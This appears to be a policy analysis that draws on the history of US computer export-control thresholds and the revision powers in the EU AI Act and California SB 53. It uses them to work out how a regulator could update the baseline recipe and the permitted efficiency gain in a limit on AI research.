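Until 2006, US export controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that this measured raw speed, not how fast a machine would do a particular job. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 countries, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, needed a licence for any computer above the threshold. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically no computers.

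The table combines figures from GAO, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

| Date | Threshold | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS | General national-security controls |
| From 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | General national-security controls |
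| October 2000 | 45,000 and 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 and a more strictly controlled group |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS | Tier 3, under a new measure |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised the threshold almost a thousandfold, or a doubling roughly every ten months on average.

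The usual reason for an increase was technological progress. Foreign availability was another reason, since a licence requirement achieves little if buyers can get an equally good machine from another country. A Stanford University study of foreign availability was important in the 1996 revision, but GAO's *Export Controls* found two significant limitations in the study. GAO's own analysis in 1998 suggested that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and US controls also applied to them.

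The 1996 rules also left exporters to determine whether a sale needed a licence. In 1997 several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without one, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress responded that November with a law that made exporters notify the government of planned sales to countries of concern. The law also requires the President to send Congress a report sixty days before changing the threshold. The report must cover the extent to which other countries already sell computers between the old and new thresholds, the military uses of those computers, and how those uses would affect national security.

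### The evidence for the 2002 increase

In December 2001 the President's report justified raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS by forecasting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the report listed as makers of these servers and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was producing them. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them.

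The Department of Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, and senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources to do so. It had relied mainly on the industry, including a letter from a coalition of computer companies that asked for the change. The director of government affairs at Unisys co-chaired the coalition.

GAO found even less on the other two subjects. According to the Department of Defense, computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of its computing needs. The President's report argued that such machines were of little use to countries without experience with them, but left out China and Russia, which had that experience. GAO concluded that the increase seemed premature. Its *Export Controls* (2001) had criticised the previous increase on similar grounds.

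The industry complained that the threshold was rising too slowly and that foreign competitors would capture the market unless it was raised. The licensing figures give this little support. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

Commerce replied to GAO that its review had been thorough and that the threshold was losing its effect because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a powerful cluster. GAO had called the controls ineffective for the same reason in 2000. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but thought that nobody could effectively control such computers any more. Defense Department officials disagreed with one another, and an October 2001 study by the department found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single large machines. A limit on individual research methods would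 have much the same weakness, since developers can combine permitted methods.

### Replacing the measure itself

By 2002 government and industry agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. It counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap processors had become very good at, so it overstated those processors' scientific usefulness by up to a factor of 2. It also arguably underrated vector supercomputers, specialised machines that process whole lists of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

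The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only double-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for other kinds. The threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a machine with vector processors and 2.5 trillion for one without. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the factor of 0.3 a rough approximation. Officials had also considered counting processors or including the speed of memory and connections, but these options were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

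The change took more than five years. GAO recommended work on new measures in December 2000. In 2002 Commerce answered that the old measure could be replaced only by changing the 1997 law that named it. The State Department added that the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, would not accept a related measure, adjusted gigaflops. Yet in December 2005 those members agreed to adjusted peak performance. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect 80 days later.

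Officials then had to convert all the other limits in the regulations. For many, they took a chip whose old rating matched the old limit, calculated its new rating and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 weighted teraFLOPS. The results were not always consistent. A limit of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002, while a lower limit of 12,000 MTOPS in another provision became 0.003. Officials may have used very different chips for the two, or one figure may be a mistake.

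They also found an outdated exemption from notifying Congress about certain sales. It applied to computers of up to 500 MTOPS, so no controlled computer could qualify after the general threshold rose to 2,000 in 1998. The exemption remained for another eight years because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it.

GAO reviewed the new threshold in *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) and could not establish why the agencies had picked 0.75 over other levels. The agencies had not recorded how they reached the decision, and they had relied partly on a list of supercomputers self-reported by owners and manufacturers. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. Defense replied that listing every military use was impractical and that computers last only three to six years. GAO answered that a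 computer too old for the United States could still be useful to another country's military.

Later revisions could also be slow. Wassenaar members agreed to raise the level again in December 2009, but the President's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Revision powers in AI law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The European Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act (a rule it makes under powers the law gives it) when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary to reflect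 the state of the art.

The Article doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, as with the thresholds in MIRI's draft. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold and GPT-5 is above it, although their capability scores are similar. But if the category is meant only for the most advanced current models, the threshold should rise as more developers exceed it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms.

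The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to one by April 2026, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months. Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it as of early December 2026.

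California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and recommend any updates, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed that power and chose to receive recommendations instead.

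The Commission can change its threshold but has no deadline for doing so. The California department has no power to make changes, although it must meet a deadline. In 2002 the American President, like the Commission, had the power to make changes and no deadline, but according to GAO he still acted early, based on an industry forecast.

### Updating the baseline and the limit together

None of these precedents concerns a baseline recipe, so applying them to one requires inference. The most important difference is that a research limit has two adjustable parts, the baseline and the permitted gain over it. If a stronger baseline would allow too much research, the regulator can lower the permitted gain at the same time.

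Suppose a new method reaches the target loss with 0.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the regulator replaces the baseline with a recipe that is 1.25 times as efficient.

| Baseline compute (FLOP) | Gain of the new method | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.67 | 1.5 | Restricted |
| 0.8 × 10^21 | 1.33 | 1.5 | Permitted |
| 0.8 × 10^21 | 1.33 | 1.2 | Restricted |

In the last row, the regulator has divided the limit by 1.25 to cancel the effect of the update. This restricts exactly the same research as before, so it is equivalent to keeping the original baseline. It also eventually stops making sense, because once the baseline is twice as efficient as the original, the limit would be 0.75 and the official baseline itself would exceed it.

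A regulator that updates the baseline therefore has to decide how much additional research to allow. If the limit stays the same, the update in the example allows every method whose gain over the old baseline was between 1.5 and 1.875. The regulator could list the previously restricted methods that would now pass, much as GAO counted the 28 computers. This would be easier than listing every possible use of those methods, which Defense considered impractical even for computers.

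Updating the baseline also requires new measurements. Officials can raise a threshold for computer speed without testing any machine again, because a machine's speed doesn't depend on the threshold. The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 are a matter of judgement, but anyone can apply them to a specification sheet. A research gain is measured relative to a baseline, so it can change when the baseline does. Dividing the old gains by the baseline's improvement gives the new ones only if the regulator makes all the comparisons at the same loss. If the regulator also moves to larger test runs, it would have to train new models to measure any method whose gains depend on scale.

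### How quickly the baseline would age

At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, training efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months, somewhat faster than the computer thresholds grew. Ordinary practice would exceed a limit of 1.5 times the baseline's efficiency about four and a half months after an update. The American government revised its thresholds every 14 months on average. If the baseline were updated at that pace, ordinary practice would be 3.6 times as efficient as the baseline by the next update.

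If the law worked, however, the baseline should go out of date much more slowly. If research effort fell to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, as Scher forecasts, and progress fell in proportion, which is a crude assumption, practice would take about 4 to 37 years to pull ahead of the baseline by a factor of 1.5. Updating the baseline every few years might then be enough. Progress could be faster than the number of researchers suggests if AI agents contribute, as the speedrun experiments show.

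Requests for frequent updates would therefore be a warning sign. When limits on computers aged quickly, it only meant that the industry was doing well, but if a baseline aged quickly under an effective halt, it would suggest that people were continuing restricted research somewhere or that the limit allowed more than intended. A regulator that updated the baseline automatically would hide this evidence and legalise the results.

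### What an update rule has to settle

The first practical choice is what should trigger an update. A yearly review like California's is predictable, but a fixed date can come too early or too late. The EU's condition that a change be necessary is more flexible, but it lets the Commission put off deciding. A regulator could combine the two by testing the baseline every year and replacing it only if several independent groups had beaten it by a set factor using public methods. This would be a kind of availability test. The failed Itanium forecast is a reason to base the test on finished runs. Wassenaar members set one level in 2005 using chipmakers' projections for the end of 2007, but a regulator can't set a baseline from projections because the recipe has to exist before anyone can run it.

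Sixty days' notice of a stronger baseline does little harm, because laboratories can wait until their work becomes legal, but the same notice of a lower limit gives them time to finish and publish work that is about to become illegal. A rule might therefore require notice only before changes that permit more research. MIRI's draft agreement similarly allows emergency changes in dangerous cases. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat the American requirement for a written analysis. GAO repeatedly found that the President's reports did not meet this requirement, but the thresholds rose anyway. A new baseline could be invalid until the analysis was complete, though a government could then block an update by delaying the analysis.

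The EU AI Act treats AI systems that predate its rules in two ways, and either could be adapted for research begun under an old baseline. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. High-risk systems already on the market are covered only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second approach suits research badly, because experiments change constantly and somebody would have to define a significant change. A simpler rule would be to fix each project's baseline and limit when it registers, and let it finish under them within a set time and amount of compute.

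The regulator would also have to say what happens to people who broke the old rule. In the example above, a laboratory that developed the method just before the update committed an offence, but would not have done so by developing it a week later. If the verdict depended on the baseline in force on the day of the official test, laboratories would have a reason to postpone the test. Using the baseline from the registration date would remove that reason.

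**Published results** are the hardest to deal with when a limit becomes stricter, because a published method keeps working and anyone can copy it. Exported computers are also difficult to track, and in 2002 the United States still had more than 700 checks to carry out on machines in China. But computers wear out, and the Defense Department could argue that old exports soon lose their value. For a published method, the regulator could keep reading and teaching legal and restrict only its use in large training runs, or only further work on it. Publications would also need to state their baseline version, because a gain of 1.4 over one version might be 1.1 over the next.

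The rule also has to specify **who may ask for a change**. In both precedents, the requests came from parties that stood to benefit, which were computer companies in the United States and governments with their own AI developers in Europe. Most requests to strengthen a baseline would probably come from laboratories whose work the change would free from restrictions. That is less of a problem than it was with computers, because the regulator can check the evidence directly. Anyone could submit a stronger recipe with its code, and the regulator could adopt it only after an independent group had repeated the result. A company with a secret recipe would have to reveal it to make its case, so most submissions would contain methods that were already public. Requests to lower the limit need different evidence, such as tests showing that models trained below the compute thresholds had become more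 dangerous. Laboratories would have little reason to supply it, so safety researchers and other governments would also need the right to ask.
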